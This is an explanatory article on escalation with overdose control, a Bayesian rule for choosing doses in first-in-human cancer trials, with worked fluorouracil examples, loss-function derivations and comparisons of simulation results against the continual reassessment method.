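# Escalation with overdose control: capping the probability that the next step goes too far

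## How first trials of cancer drugs choose a dose

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) is a statistical rule for choosing each patient's dose in the first human trials of a cancer drug. It caps the probability that the next patient's dose is above the highest dose the trial treats as tolerable. The rule is Bayesian, which means that investigators express what they do not know as probabilities and revise them as results come in. The statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced it in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998) to meet what they called the "ethical need to control the probability of overdosing".

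Phase I is the first stage of testing a drug in people. A phase I cancer trial is meant to find a dose that later trials (phases II and III) use to test whether the drug works. The participants are typically patients with advanced cancer who have exhausted the standard treatments, according to *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010). *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) describes the absence of healthy volunteers as peculiar to cancer research. Patients enter the trial a few at a time, and all of them receive the drug.

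These trials enroll patients rather than healthy volunteers because most of the older cancer drugs are cytotoxic, meaning they kill cells, including healthy ones. A healthy volunteer would face that danger with no medical benefit, while a patient with a progressing cancer has to weigh it against poor alternatives. Weber, Levit and colleagues (2016), in *Reaffirming and Clarifying the American Society of Clinical Oncology's Policy Statement*, describe the usual alternatives as stopping anticancer treatment and managing symptoms, or taking drugs approved for some other use with little evidence that they help.

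Investigators also accept some toxicity because they take it as a sign that the dose is high enough to have an effect. With cytotoxic drugs, a higher dose brings both more side effects and more benefit. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) write in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* that if no patient had any toxic side effect, they would not expect any therapeutic effect. The assumption is weaker for newer drugs that act on a specific molecular target. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009) write in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* that some of these drugs work at doses that cause no serious side effects. For such a drug, the highest tolerable dose need not be the best one.

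Investigators also have a practical reason to base the dose on side effects. They decide whether to raise it after one cycle of treatment, usually three to six weeks. But Tighiouart and Rogatko point out that tumour shrinkage or longer survival takes months or years to show.

### Dose-limiting toxicity and the maximum tolerated dose

A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Investigators fix the exact definition before the trial, and it differs from trial to trial. In *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues (2020) describe a trial of two drugs in advanced stomach cancer where a DLT meant either fever with a shortage of white blood cells or any other grade 3 or 4 side effect except hair loss. On the standard scales, grade 3 is severe and grade 4 is life-threatening. Each patient is then counted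 as either having had a DLT or not.

Patients tolerate different doses, so no single dose separates safe from harmful for everyone. Investigators therefore choose a target toxicity rate, θ, which is the share of patients with a DLT that the trial accepts. O'Quigley and Conaway give 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33 as common values, and Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, mention trials that used rates as high as 0.4. Investigators set θ fairly high if the expected DLT is reversible and low if it could be fatal.

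The maximum tolerated dose (MTD), written γ, is the dose at which the probability of a DLT equals θ:

P(DLT | dose = γ) = θ

O'Quigley and Conaway suggest imagining that each patient has a personal threshold, a dose below which he or she has no DLT and above which a DLT is certain. The MTD is then a percentile of those thresholds. With θ at one third, it is the dose that reaches or passes the threshold of one patient in three. It describes a population, and a patient who receives it still has a one-in-three chance of a DLT.

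The definition of the MTD varies. According to Le Tourneau and colleagues, in American trials that don't use a statistical model, the MTD is the highest dose level at which no more than 33% of patients have a DLT. In Europe and Japan, it has meant the lowest level at which at least 33% do, a dose that investigators have already judged too toxic. Model-based designs, including EWOC, use the definition in the formula.

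### Too much and too little

In this literature, an overdose is any dose above the true MTD, whether or not it harms the patient, and an underdose is any dose below the true MTD. If θ is one third, for example, a dose that causes DLTs in 40% of people is an overdose, even though a patient who receives it will more likely than not have no DLT. The true MTD stays unknown even after a real trial ends, so statisticians can count overdoses exactly only in simulations, where they set the MTD themselves.

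An underdose would be a safe mistake in a healthy volunteer, but a patient in one of these trials can spend weeks of a short remaining life on a dose with little prospect of slowing the disease. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) report in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* that most of these patients enrol in the hope of direct medical benefit. According to O'Quigley and Conaway, traditional designs underdose patients more often than they overdose them. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, cite earlier work which found that substantial numbers of phase I patients had received doses that were, in retrospect, non-therapeutic.

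How much an underdosed patient loses depends on how much the drug could have done at a better dose, and the evidence on this is rough. Heynemann and colleagues compare three reviews of phase I trials run through a programme of the US National Cancer Institute. Tumours responded on scans in 4.2% of patients in 1974–1982, 10.6% in 1991–2002 and 12.2% in 2000–2019, while deaths from toxicity stayed at roughly 0.5% to 0.7%. A response on a scan does not guarantee a longer or better life, and the reviews differed somewhat in their criteria. The figures are also averages over whole trials, so they do not show how responses varied with the dose.

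Jonathan Kimmelman, a critic of the oncology society's policy on these trials, argues that a doctor's intention to treat is no evidence that the patient benefits. Weber and colleagues concede that intent alone is not enough. They argue that the trials must also have the potential to help, and that their designs should limit the risk of a dose too low to work. This disagreement affects how cautious a dosing rule should be. The more promising a drug is, the more patients in the trial lose from slow escalation, and they lose very little if the drug has almost nothing to offer at any dose.

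### The 3+3 rule

The traditional way to raise the dose from a low starting point is the 3+3 rule, which Wheeler and colleagues still described in 2019 as the design of most phase I trials. Investigators fix the dose levels in advance and treat three patients at the lowest. If none has a DLT, the next three patients receive the next level up. If one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same level, and the dose rises only if none of them has one. Escalation stops once two patients at a level have had DLTs, and the level below becomes the recommended dose. The stomach-cancer trial followed this rule while it raised one of its two drugs, fluorouracil, in steps of 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day. One patient had a DLT at 500 mg, but three more patients at that level had none. Two patients then had DLTs at 750 mg, so the investigators recommended 500 mg.

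Investigators using the rule decide whether to raise the dose based only on the results at the current level, without choosing θ or calculating a probability.

### Prior, posterior and quantile

A Bayesian design starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes uncertainty about the MTD before accounting for the trial's data. One such prior can be pictured as a hundred counters spread evenly along a ruler marked in doses from 100 to 500 mg, with each counter representing a 1% probability that the true MTD lies at that spot.

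Now a patient receives 200 mg and has no DLT. If the MTD were 200 mg and θ one third, that outcome had a probability of two thirds, so a counter at 200 keeps two thirds of its weight. If the MTD were 400 mg, a dose of 200 mg would be milder. If it caused a DLT in, say, one patient in ten, a counter at 400 would keep nine tenths of its weight. The statistician does this along the whole ruler and then scales the weights so that they again add up to a hundred. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the data, which puts more weight on higher doses than the prior did. If the patient had had a DLT, the counter at 200 would have kept a third of its weight and the one at 400 only a tenth. The posterior would then have shifted towards low doses, and by more, because a DLT at 200 mg is much stronger evidence for a low MTD than its absence is for a high one. The posterior becomes the prior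 for the next patient.

A quantile is the dose with a given share of the probability below it. In the even starting spread, a quarter of the probability lies below 200 mg, so 200 mg is the 0.25-quantile. The 0.5-quantile, or median, is 300 mg. The share below any dose is the probability that the true MTD is lower than that dose, and therefore that the dose is an overdose. Choosing a quantile thus means choosing a probability of overdose.

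### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher brought this way of reasoning into cancer trials with *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They wanted to reconcile the search for a dose with doctors' ordinary duty to their patients, and proposed concentrating treatment at the best estimate of the target dose given all the evidence so far. In O'Quigley and Conaway's restatement, each patient should receive the dose that the investigators would have named as the MTD if the trial had stopped just before that patient entered.

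The continual reassessment method (CRM) needs a model in which the probability of a DLT rises with the dose, and a starting guess of that probability at each dose level. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* describes a trial in advanced leukaemia that used the CRM with five dose levels, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre a day. From experience and the literature, the investigators guessed DLT probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%, and they set θ at 33%. They gave three patients the lowest level, recorded the DLTs, and updated the probabilities at all five levels. The next three patients were to receive the level whose updated probability was closest to 33%, and so on until the trial reached its planned size or met a condition for stopping. Results at one level thus inform the estimates at every other level, which does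 not happen under the 3+3 rule. The original CRM would have treated the first patient at the level whose guessed probability was closest to θ, here the fourth, but many investigators have since preferred to begin lower.

### Why the best estimate is so often too high

The best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose sits near the middle of the values that remain plausible, so a patient given that dose has a roughly even chance of being overdosed. If the estimate is the posterior median, the probability is 50% by definition, because half of the posterior probability lies below it. Bartroff and Lai describe the continual reassessment method (CRM) as using the posterior mean, which falls slightly above or below the median when the distribution is skewed.

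Tighiouart and Rogatko give figures for a trial of a drug code-named R115777. After 33 patients, the most probable value of the MTD was 323 mg per square metre, and the median was 328. Giving the next patient 323 would have carried a 47% risk of overdose, because 47% of the posterior lay below that dose. The MTD was still poorly known, since the interval that held 95% of the posterior ran from 160.5 to 536.1.

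More data would not have changed those odds. As evidence accumulates, the posterior narrows and the estimate is likely to be closer to the truth, but half the probability still lies on each side of the median. This may matter little late in a trial. Bartroff and Lai observe that a dose somewhat above the MTD can carry a DLT probability hardly higher than θ, depending on how steeply the curve rises. At the start, however, the probability is spread across the whole dose range, so a dose at the median could be far above the MTD.

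Critics of the CRM have had two separate worries. The first is about the best estimate itself. The posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, which penalizes a dose that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, and Babb, Rogatko and Zacks doubted that this symmetry suits a toxic drug. The second worry is that a wrong model can send patients to unacceptably high doses, which Le Tourneau and colleagues give as the reason the original method was poorly received. EWOC answers the first worry but only partly protects against the second, because the probability of overdose that it limits also comes from a model.

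Babb, Rogatko and Zacks shifted the choice toward lower doses. Before the trial, the investigators decide what probability of overdose they will accept for the next patient. This probability, written here as α and normally set below one half, is called the feasibility bound, the standard name used in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017). EWOC gives the next patient the highest dose whose probability of being an overdose, on all the evidence so far, does not exceed α. This dose is the α-quantile of the posterior distribution of the MTD.

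## The fluorouracil trial: choosing each dose under a cap on the probability of overdose

To find the α-quantile, investigators need a posterior distribution for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which requires a model of how the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rises with the dose. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks worked through the calculation for a trial of 5-fluorouracil, which was also escalated in the stomach-cancer trial. The patients had malignant solid tumours, according to Wheeler and colleagues. Each also received 20 mg per square metre (mg/m²) of leucovorin, which strengthens the effect of fluorouracil, and 0.5 mg/m² of topotecan, another cancer drug. Only the fluorouracil dose varied, within a range of 140 to 425 mg/m².

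The trial had a target toxicity rate θ of one third, which defines the MTD, and a feasibility bound α of 0.25, which limits the probability that the chosen dose exceeds the MTD.

### A curve drawn through two points

The model is a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the dose x rises:

P(DLT | dose = x) = exp(β0 + β1x) / (1 + exp(β0 + β1x))

β1 sets how steeply the curve climbs, and β0 shifts it towards lower or higher doses. The same model looks simpler on the logit scale, where logit(p) means the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale the curve becomes a straight line, β0 + β1x.

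Few doctors could say what they believe about β0. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks therefore rewrote the model in terms of two quantities that doctors can discuss. One is the MTD itself, γ. The other is ρ0, the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose. Two points determine a straight line, and these two quantities supply them: the line passes through logit(ρ0) at the lowest dose, x_min, and through logit(θ) at γ. The probability of a DLT at any other dose follows from how far that dose lies along the way from x_min to γ:

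logit P(DLT | x) = logit(ρ0) + [logit(θ) − logit(ρ0)] × (x − x_min) / (γ − x_min)

Tighiouart and Rogatko point out the practical advantage that investigators may already have some evidence about ρ0, because they often run preliminary studies at or near the starting dose.

The model requires the probability of a DLT to rise with the dose, so ρ0 must be smaller than θ and the MTD must lie above the lowest dose. The design therefore assumes that the starting dose is safe, relying on what the investigators knew before the trial.

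### The priors and the second patient's dose

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed uniform priors. Before the trial, they took the MTD to be equally likely to lie anywhere between 140 and 425 mg/m², and ρ0 anywhere between 0 and one third. They also treated the two as independent, so learning one would not change the probabilities for the other.

The first patient receives 140 mg/m². Suppose that this patient has no DLT. The probability of that outcome is 1 − ρ0, which does not depend on γ. The result makes low values of ρ0 more plausible, but it leaves the distribution of the MTD exactly where it was. The 0.25-quantile is therefore still a quarter of the way up the dose range, and the second patient receives

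140 + 0.25 × (425 − 140) = 140 + 0.25 × 285 ≈ 211 mg/m²

The dose rose by half after one patient, and that patient's result did not affect the size of the step, which depends only on α and the dose range the investigators chose. If they had set the top of the range at 600 mg/m², the second patient would have received 255 mg/m². Wheeler and colleagues note that clinicians may find the second dose too high so early in a trial, which is one reason some trials begin with a smaller α and raise it later.

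The design needs a separate rule for a DLT in the first patient for the same reason. The probability of that outcome is ρ0, which again does not depend on γ, so the distribution of the MTD would not change. The formula would then raise the dose from 140 to 211 mg/m² for the second patient, despite the first patient's severe reaction. Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend stopping the trial in this case. Wheeler and colleagues also mention suspending it while the investigators reconsider the dose range. All later calculations assume that the first patient had no DLT.

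Under the uniform prior, ρ0 lies between 0 and one third and averages one sixth, so the model predicts a 17% chance that the trial ends with its first patient. That is pessimistic for a dose chosen for its safety. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I*, Bartroff and Lai (2010) describe a version in which investigators set their own upper limit for ρ0. With a limit of 0.2, for example, the chance falls to 10%.

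Tighiouart and Rogatko also doubt that the two quantities are independent. If DLTs are already fairly common at the lowest dose, the MTD is probably not far above it. In earlier work with Babb, they used priors that linked a high ρ0 to a low MTD, so that even the first patient's result would shift the estimate. They found that one such prior made the trial safer than independent priors did, with almost no loss of precision in the final estimate.

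### One update by hand

From the second patient onwards, each result changes the distribution of the MTD. Here is an invented example, simplified so that a reader can check it with a calculator. Suppose that the MTD can take only six values, 175, 225, 275, 325, 375 or 425 mg/m², each with a probability of one sixth, and that ρ0 is known to be 0.05. The rule gives the next patient the highest of these doses whose probability of being an overdose is at most 0.25. At 225 mg/m², that probability is one sixth, or 0.17, because only an MTD of 175 would make it an overdose. At 275 it is two sixths, or 0.33, which is too high, so the patient receives 225.

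The next step is to calculate the probability of a DLT at 225 under each possible MTD. If the MTD is 275, it lies 135 mg above the lowest dose. The dose of 225 lies 85 mg above the lowest dose, which is 63% of the way to the MTD. On the logit scale, ρ0 is −2.94 and θ is −0.69, a difference of 2.25. The line's value at 225 is therefore −2.94 + 0.63 × 2.25, or about −1.53, which corresponds to a DLT probability of 0.18. The second column of the table shows this probability for all six possible MTDs.

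| Possible MTD (mg/m²) | Probability of a DLT at 225 | Probability of this MTD after no DLT | Probability of this MTD after a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.926 | 0.018 | 0.524 |
| 225 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| 275 | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.101 |
| 325 | 0.129 | 0.206 | 0.073 |
| 375 | 0.106 | 0.211 | 0.060 |
| 425 | 0.093 | 0.214 | 0.053 |

The last two columns come from reweighting the six possible MTDs, as with the counters on the ruler. Since all six began with equal weight, the new probability of each MTD is the probability of the observed outcome under that MTD, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all six. If the MTD were 175, the probability of seeing no DLT would be only 0.074. The six probabilities add up to 4.23, so the probability that the MTD is 175 is now 0.074/4.23, or 0.018.

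If the patient had no DLT, the probability that the MTD lies below 275 is 0.018 + 0.157, or 0.175. That is within the cap, so the next patient may receive 275. The probability that the MTD lies below 325 is 0.369, so 325 is still too high. If the patient did have a DLT, the probability that the MTD is 175 rises from 0.17 to 0.52. A dose of 225 would then have a 52% chance of being an overdose, so the next patient's dose goes down to 175.

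Suppose there was no DLT and the next patient receives 275. If this patient has no DLT either, the probability of overdose at 325 falls to 0.26. That is still just above the cap, so another patient receives 275. If there is a DLT at 275, the dose drops to 225 but no further, because an earlier patient tolerated 225, which makes an MTD of 175 very unlikely.

The table also shows how much overdoses can vary in severity. If the MTD were 175, a dose of 225 would cause a DLT in 93% of patients. The cap made this case improbable but did not reduce its severity, because any dose above the MTD counts the same, however far above it is.

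### The full calculation

In the actual design, γ and ρ0 can each take any value in their ranges, so the sums become integrals. For every pair of values, the model gives a probability p_i that patient i would have a DLT at the dose he or she received. The probability of the whole record of n patients is the product of p_i for each patient who had a DLT and 1 − p_i for each who did not. Multiplying this product by the prior gives the relative weight of the pair. The analyst then adds up the weights over all values of ρ0, which leaves a posterior distribution for the MTD alone:

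H_n(g) = P(γ ≤ g | results of the first n patients)

The next patient receives the dose at which this probability reaches α:

x_(n+1) = H_n⁻¹(α)

A computer does the integration numerically, and Tighiouart and Rogatko describe free software for it. They add that investigators can calculate a new patient's dose from the results they have, without waiting for every earlier result. This is useful when it takes weeks to learn whether a patient has had a DLT. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks suggested using the posterior mean of the MTD as the recommended dose at the end of the trial, so the cap applies to the doses given during the trial but not to the recommended dose.

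### When the drug comes in fixed doses

The formula can produce any number, such as 211.25 mg/m², but most phase I trials use five or six dose levels chosen in advance. *Comparison Between Continuous and Discrete Doses Using Escalation with Overdose Control* (Diniz, Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2017) first calculates the exact dose, then rounds it either down or to the nearest level. Wheeler and colleagues simulated the fluorouracil trial with levels at 150, 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 mg/m². With these levels, the second patient's dose of 211.25 rounds to 200 under both methods. If the exact dose later rose to 230, rounding down would still give 200, but rounding to the nearest level would give 250, where the probability of overdose would exceed the cap.

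Tighiouart and Rogatko allow small breaches of this kind within two tolerances that the investigators set in advance. One limits how far the chosen level may lie above the exact dose, and the other limits how far the probability of overdose may exceed α. In the worked illustration, 325 mg/m² had a probability of overdose of 0.26 after two patients without a DLT. The next patient could have received it under tolerances of 0.02 for the probability and 50 mg for the dose.

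Diniz and colleagues measured how much worse the method performs with a coarse set of dose levels. They simulated trials of 20, 40 and 60 patients on a dose range scaled from 0 to 1, with true MTDs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and four different shapes for the true curve. They compared a continuous range with evenly spaced sets of 21, 11, 6 and 5 doses, rounding to the nearest dose and never skipping one. Their cap began at 5% and rose during the trial, so the results do not apply exactly to a fixed cap of 25%.

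The fixed levels caused no more DLTs on average than the continuous range. But with fewer levels, the error in the estimated MTD was larger, and the share of patients with a DLT was more often far from the target. The set of five did worst, since two of the four true MTDs had no level within 15% of them. The set of six happened to include all four true MTDs, and it was better than the continuous range at finding the MTD. Investigators in a real trial could not ensure this without already knowing the MTD. Diniz and colleagues conclude that a continuous range is the better choice when little is known about the MTD.

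### The highest dose that the cap allows

Giving every patient 140 mg/m² would satisfy the cap, because the model assumes that this dose is not an overdose. But it would underdose most of them and provide almost no information about the MTD. Zacks, Rogatko and Babb (1998), in *Optimal Bayesian-feasible dose escalation for cancer phase I trials*, therefore asked which of the designs that satisfy the cap underdoses patients least.

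They called a design Bayesian-feasible at level 1 − α if it keeps to the cap for every patient:

P(x_n ≤ γ | results of the first n − 1 patients) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.25, the investigators must be at least 75% sure that each dose is not above the MTD. Zacks and colleagues measured underdosing by the expected shortfall, the average distance from the dose up to the MTD, with an overdose counted as zero. They showed that EWOC has the smallest total expected shortfall across patients of any Bayesian-feasible design, however many patients there are.

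On any given evidence, a higher dose has a smaller expected shortfall, so the α-quantile, the highest dose the cap permits, has the smallest expected shortfall of any permitted dose. For the second fluorouracil patient, with the MTD spread evenly from 140 to 425 mg/m², the expected shortfall is 142.5 mg/m² at a dose of 140 mg/m² and about 80 mg/m² at the EWOC dose of 211 mg/m².

Under the same distribution, a best-estimate rule without a cap would give this patient the median, 282.5 mg/m². The expected shortfall would be 36 mg, and so would the expected excess, the average distance by which the dose overshoots the MTD. At the capped dose of 211 mg/m², the expected excess is 9 mg. The cap therefore reduces the expected excess by 27 mg but increases the expected shortfall by 44 mg. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse an overdose is than an underdose, and choosing α implies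 a judgment about that.

The simple argument compares doses on the same evidence. But the dose also affects what investigators learn from each patient, and they may learn little that would help the next patient from a dose that suits this one. Bartroff and Lai call EWOC and the continual reassessment method (CRM) "myopic" because both choose the best dose for the current patient without accounting for the value of the result to later patients or to the final estimate of the MTD.

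Bartroff and Lai describe a design by Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger that also caps the probability of overdose but picks the most informative permitted dose instead of the highest. Its cap can be looser than the one in EWOC because it can apply to a dose with a DLT rate above θ. For example, investigators in the fluorouracil trial could have limited the probability of exceeding the dose that causes DLTs in half of patients.

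### Why a cautious rule still reaches the MTD

Zacks and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the dose EWOC chooses converges to the true MTD as the number of patients grows, even though EWOC always aims below the middle of the posterior. Convergence here means that the probability of the dose being more than any fixed distance from the true MTD shrinks to zero.

This happens because the quantiles move closer together as the posterior narrows. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 0.25-quantile lies about two thirds of a standard deviation below the median, so the EWOC dose is about 40 mg below the median when the standard deviation is 60 mg, but only about 4 mg below it when the standard deviation has fallen to 6 mg. The probability of overdose stays at 25% throughout, but any overdose is likely to be very small by the end.

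The theorem applies to a simpler model than the one in the fluorouracil trial. As Tighiouart and Rogatko set it out, investigators already know a dose at which nobody has a DLT and a higher dose at which the probability of a DLT takes a known value. The only unknown is the steepness of the curve between them, and this determines the MTD. The conditions are as follows:

- The true steepness lies within limits that the investigators set beforehand, which also confines the MTD to a bounded range.
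- The prior spreads its probability evenly between those limits.
- At every dose in use, the probability of a DLT stays away from 0 and from 1.
- The curve is smooth, and it is nowhere flat or infinitely steep.

The last two conditions ensure that patients' results keep adding information about the MTD. Even a long series of results would add little if almost nobody had a DLT at the doses in use, or if the probability of a DLT barely changed with the dose. The bounded range matters because any value that the prior rules out has zero posterior probability, whatever the data.

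The fluorouracil model has two unknowns, ρ0 and γ, so this theorem does not cover it. The model also caps the MTD at 425 mg/m². According to Tighiouart and Rogatko, if the true MTD is above the cap and no DLTs occur, the dose rises in smaller and smaller steps as it nears the cap and never reaches the MTD. The priors they developed with Babb avoid this by setting no upper limit on the MTD, but this also removes a safeguard, the upper boundary that Diniz and colleagues say investigators would never cross.

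### The first simulations

A proof about infinitely many patients is of limited use to a trial that enrols a few dozen, so in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, Babb, Rogatko and Zacks used simulations to see how the design would perform in practice. They compared EWOC with a version of the CRM and with six methods that do not model the whole curve. Four were up-and-down designs, which move the dose up or down a step according to the latest results. The other two used stochastic approximation, in which the steps shrink as the trial goes on.

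EWOC gave fewer patients very low or severely toxic doses than the six simpler methods did, and it estimated the MTD with less error. Compared with the CRM, it overdosed a smaller share of patients and caused fewer DLTs, and its estimates of the MTD were about as accurate.

Later work was less favourable to EWOC. Tighiouart and Rogatko report that Chu, Lin and Shih extensively simulated EWOC and several versions of the CRM, checking after each patient whether the dose each design would recommend was the true MTD. With a fixed α, EWOC again gave fewer patients doses above the MTD, but the CRM generally found the MTD sooner.

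## The fluorouracil trial simulated under other penalties for overdose

For the second fluorouracil patient, the cap lowers the expected overdose by 27 mg and raises the expected underdose by 44 mg, compared with giving the median. For investigators who consider a milligram of overdose as bad as a milligram of underdose, the median is the better choice. The cap becomes worthwhile once they consider the overdose about 1.7 times as bad, and a cap of 25% implies that they consider it three times as bad.

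### The penalty implied by a cap

Statisticians call the penalty for a wrong decision a loss. Bartroff and Lai write the loss behind EWOC as follows, where x is the dose and γ is the true MTD:

loss = α(γ − x) if the dose is too low

loss = (1 − α)(x − γ) if the dose is too high

With α below one half, each milligram above the MTD adds more to this loss than each milligram below it. Since the investigators do not know the MTD, they can only minimize the expected loss, which is the average loss over the MTD's posterior distribution.

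Suppose they are considering a dose x and wonder whether to add one more milligram. Let H(x) be the posterior probability that x is already an overdose. If it is, the extra milligram adds 1 − α to the loss. If it is not, which has probability 1 − H(x), the extra milligram takes α off the loss. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − α) × H(x) − α × (1 − H(x)) = H(x) − α

The derivative is negative while H(x) is below α and positive once H(x) is above α, so the expected loss is smallest where H(x) equals α, which is the dose EWOC gives. Investigators who cap the probability of overdose at α would therefore give each patient the same dose as investigators who minimize this loss.

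The ratio of the two penalties is (1 − α)/α. The table shows this ratio for four caps, along with the dose the second fluorouracil patient would receive under each.

| Cap α | Cost of 1 mg too much, relative to 1 mg too little | Second patient's dose (mg/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 282.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 168.5 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 143 |

A cap of 1% means accepting up to 99 mg of underdose to avoid 1 mg of overdose. The second patient would receive only 3 mg more than the first. Bartroff and Lai note that Babb, Rogatko and Zacks set α slightly below θ in their examples. This choice doesn't follow from the derivation, where θ defines the MTD and α sets the penalty for missing it. But investigators who choose a low θ because the expected DLT could be fatal would also have reason to choose a low α.

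The cap counts all overdoses alike, but it leads to the same dose as the loss because the loss grows in proportion to the size of the overdose. In the invented example with six possible MTDs from 175 to 425 mg/m², let the loss be 1 for each mg/m² of underdose and 3 for each mg/m² of overdose. The expected loss is 108 at a dose of 225 and 125 at a dose of 275, so 225 is the better choice. If the lowest possible MTD were 150 instead of 175, both expected losses would rise by 12.5, and 225 would still be better by the same margin. A proportional loss therefore gives no extra protection against extreme overdoses. That would require a penalty per mg/m² that increases with the size of the overdose.

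### Squared error, toxicity rates and the next patient

Bartroff and Lai simulated the fluorouracil trial under three other losses. The first is squared error, (x − γ)², the symmetric loss behind the version of the CRM that uses the posterior mean. It penalises a miss of 100 mg four times as heavily as a miss of 50 mg. The CRM results below apply only to this version, not to the one used in the leukaemia trial.

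Their "inverted" loss measures the error in DLT rates instead of milligrams. If p(x) is the true probability of a DLT at dose x, the loss is 0.25 × (θ − p(x)) for an underdose and 0.75 × (p(x) − θ) for an overdose. The same error in dose can be a large or small error in DLT rate. Suppose the MTD is 226.7 mg/m² and a patient receives 300. If the DLT rate at the lowest dose is 5%, the curve is steep and the rate at 300 is 77%. If the rate at the lowest dose is 30%, the curve is almost flat and the rate at 300 is only 36%. EWOC's loss is the same in both cases, but the inverted loss is about 15 times as large when the curve is steep.

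The third loss looks ahead to the next patient:

loss = (EWOC loss for this patient) + λ × (expected EWOC loss for the next patient)

To evaluate a candidate dose, the computer calculates the posterior after a DLT and after no DLT. It finds the best dose for the next patient in each case, calculates the expected loss at that dose, and averages the two losses according to how likely each outcome is. The weight λ can exceed 1 because the next patient represents all later patients.

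In the six-MTD example, treating the current patient at 225 mg/m² leaves the next patient with an expected loss of 82. A dose of 275 would lower that to 78, because the outcome would better distinguish low MTDs from high ones. With λ at 1, the total is 190 for 225 and 203 for 275, so the current patient still receives 225. If λ is above about 5, the patient receives 275, which has a 33% probability of being an overdose. A look-ahead rule that uses EWOC's loss can therefore exceed the 25% cap, because it counts the benefit of information to later patients as well as the current patient's risk.

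### The simulated trials

Each simulated trial had 24 patients and used the model and priors of the original design. Each result comes from 10,000 trials. In one set, Bartroff and Lai drew a new MTD and a new DLT rate at the lowest dose, ρ0, from the prior for each trial. In three other sets, they fixed both values for all 10,000 trials. Their version of EWOC raised the cap steadily from 0.25 to 0.5 during the trial. The table gives the share of doses above the MTD, followed by the share of patients with a DLT.

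| True drug | EWOC with a rising cap | Inverted loss | CRM with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw from the prior each time | 37.4% / 33.5% | 17.5% / 26.6% | 55.6% / 39.1% |
| MTD 403.9, ρ0 = 0.07 | 0% / 20.6% | 0% / 10.3% | 2.3% / 24.9% |
| MTD 269.1, ρ0 = 0.19 | 32.8% / 32.6% | 0% / 25.4% | 83.1% / 38.2% |
| MTD 226.7, ρ0 = 0.30 | 73.2% / 34.2% | 54.3% / 32.7% | 93.5% / 36.6% |

The CRM gave more overdoses and caused more DLTs than EWOC in every set. This was also true of the second fixed drug, where the CRM's estimates of the MTD were no better. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 52 mg for the CRM and 47.5 mg for EWOC.

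The inverted loss looks safest in the table, in large part because it underdosed patients. For the drug with an MTD of 403.9, 10.3% of patients had a DLT, far below the target of one third, and the final MTD estimate was on average 152 mg too low. Over drugs drawn from the prior, the typical error was 76 mg, compared with 61.5 mg for EWOC. The inverted loss did best where the MTD was low and the curve was flat. For the drug with an MTD of 226.7, its typical error was 17 mg, compared with 74 mg for EWOC.

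The inverted-loss design gave each patient the dose with the smallest expected inverted loss at the time, but this did not minimize the total over the trial. Over drugs drawn from the prior, the total inverted loss across the 24 patients averaged 1.44, compared with 1.03 for EWOC, which minimizes a different loss. Bartroff and Lai suggest that the posterior distribution of the DLT rate varies most around the middle of its range, including near one third, and that this led to low doses early in the trial.

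Over drugs drawn from the prior, the look-ahead design had a lower total EWOC loss than EWOC with a rising cap, by about 6% with the larger λ and about 3% with the smaller. With the larger λ, 27.0% of patients received an overdose and 29.1% had a DLT. That version's typical error was 59 mg, slightly less than EWOC's. However, in about 14% of its steps the dose rose right after a DLT or fell right after a patient had none, which clinicians may find hard to accept.

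### An average over possible drugs

In the first row of the table, the cap rose from 25% to 50% and averaged 37.5%, and 37.4% of doses exceeded the MTD. EWOC's cap guarantees this agreement when, as here, the simulation draws its drugs from the same prior that the design uses. Among simulated trials with the same record of doses and results so far, the drugs are distributed exactly as the posterior describes, so the share of trials in which the next dose is an overdose equals the cap at that point.

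The 25% cap limits the probability of overdose averaged over the possible drugs in the prior, but it doesn't guarantee that limit for the single drug a real trial tests. If the first patient has no DLT, the second patient gets 211 mg/m² whatever the drug. That dose is certain to be an overdose if the drug's MTD is below 211 mg/m², and certain not to be if the MTD is higher.

With the true MTD fixed at 226.7 mg/m², 73.2% of doses were overdoses, almost twice the average cap. This drug's DLT rate is 30% at the lowest dose and only 42% at the highest, 425 mg/m². Patients' results therefore provide little information about where the MTD lies, and the posterior tends to stay close to the prior, whose median is 282.5 mg/m². As the cap rises towards 50%, the dose moves towards that median, which is well above the true MTD.

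The same flat curve kept the harm small. The DLT rate in these trials was 34.2%, less than a percentage point above the target, so the share of overdoses greatly overstates the design's danger for this drug. The average also includes the opposite case, the drug with an MTD of 403.9. EWOC never overdosed a patient with it, but the DLT rate was only 20.6%, and EWOC underestimated the MTD by 51 mg on average.

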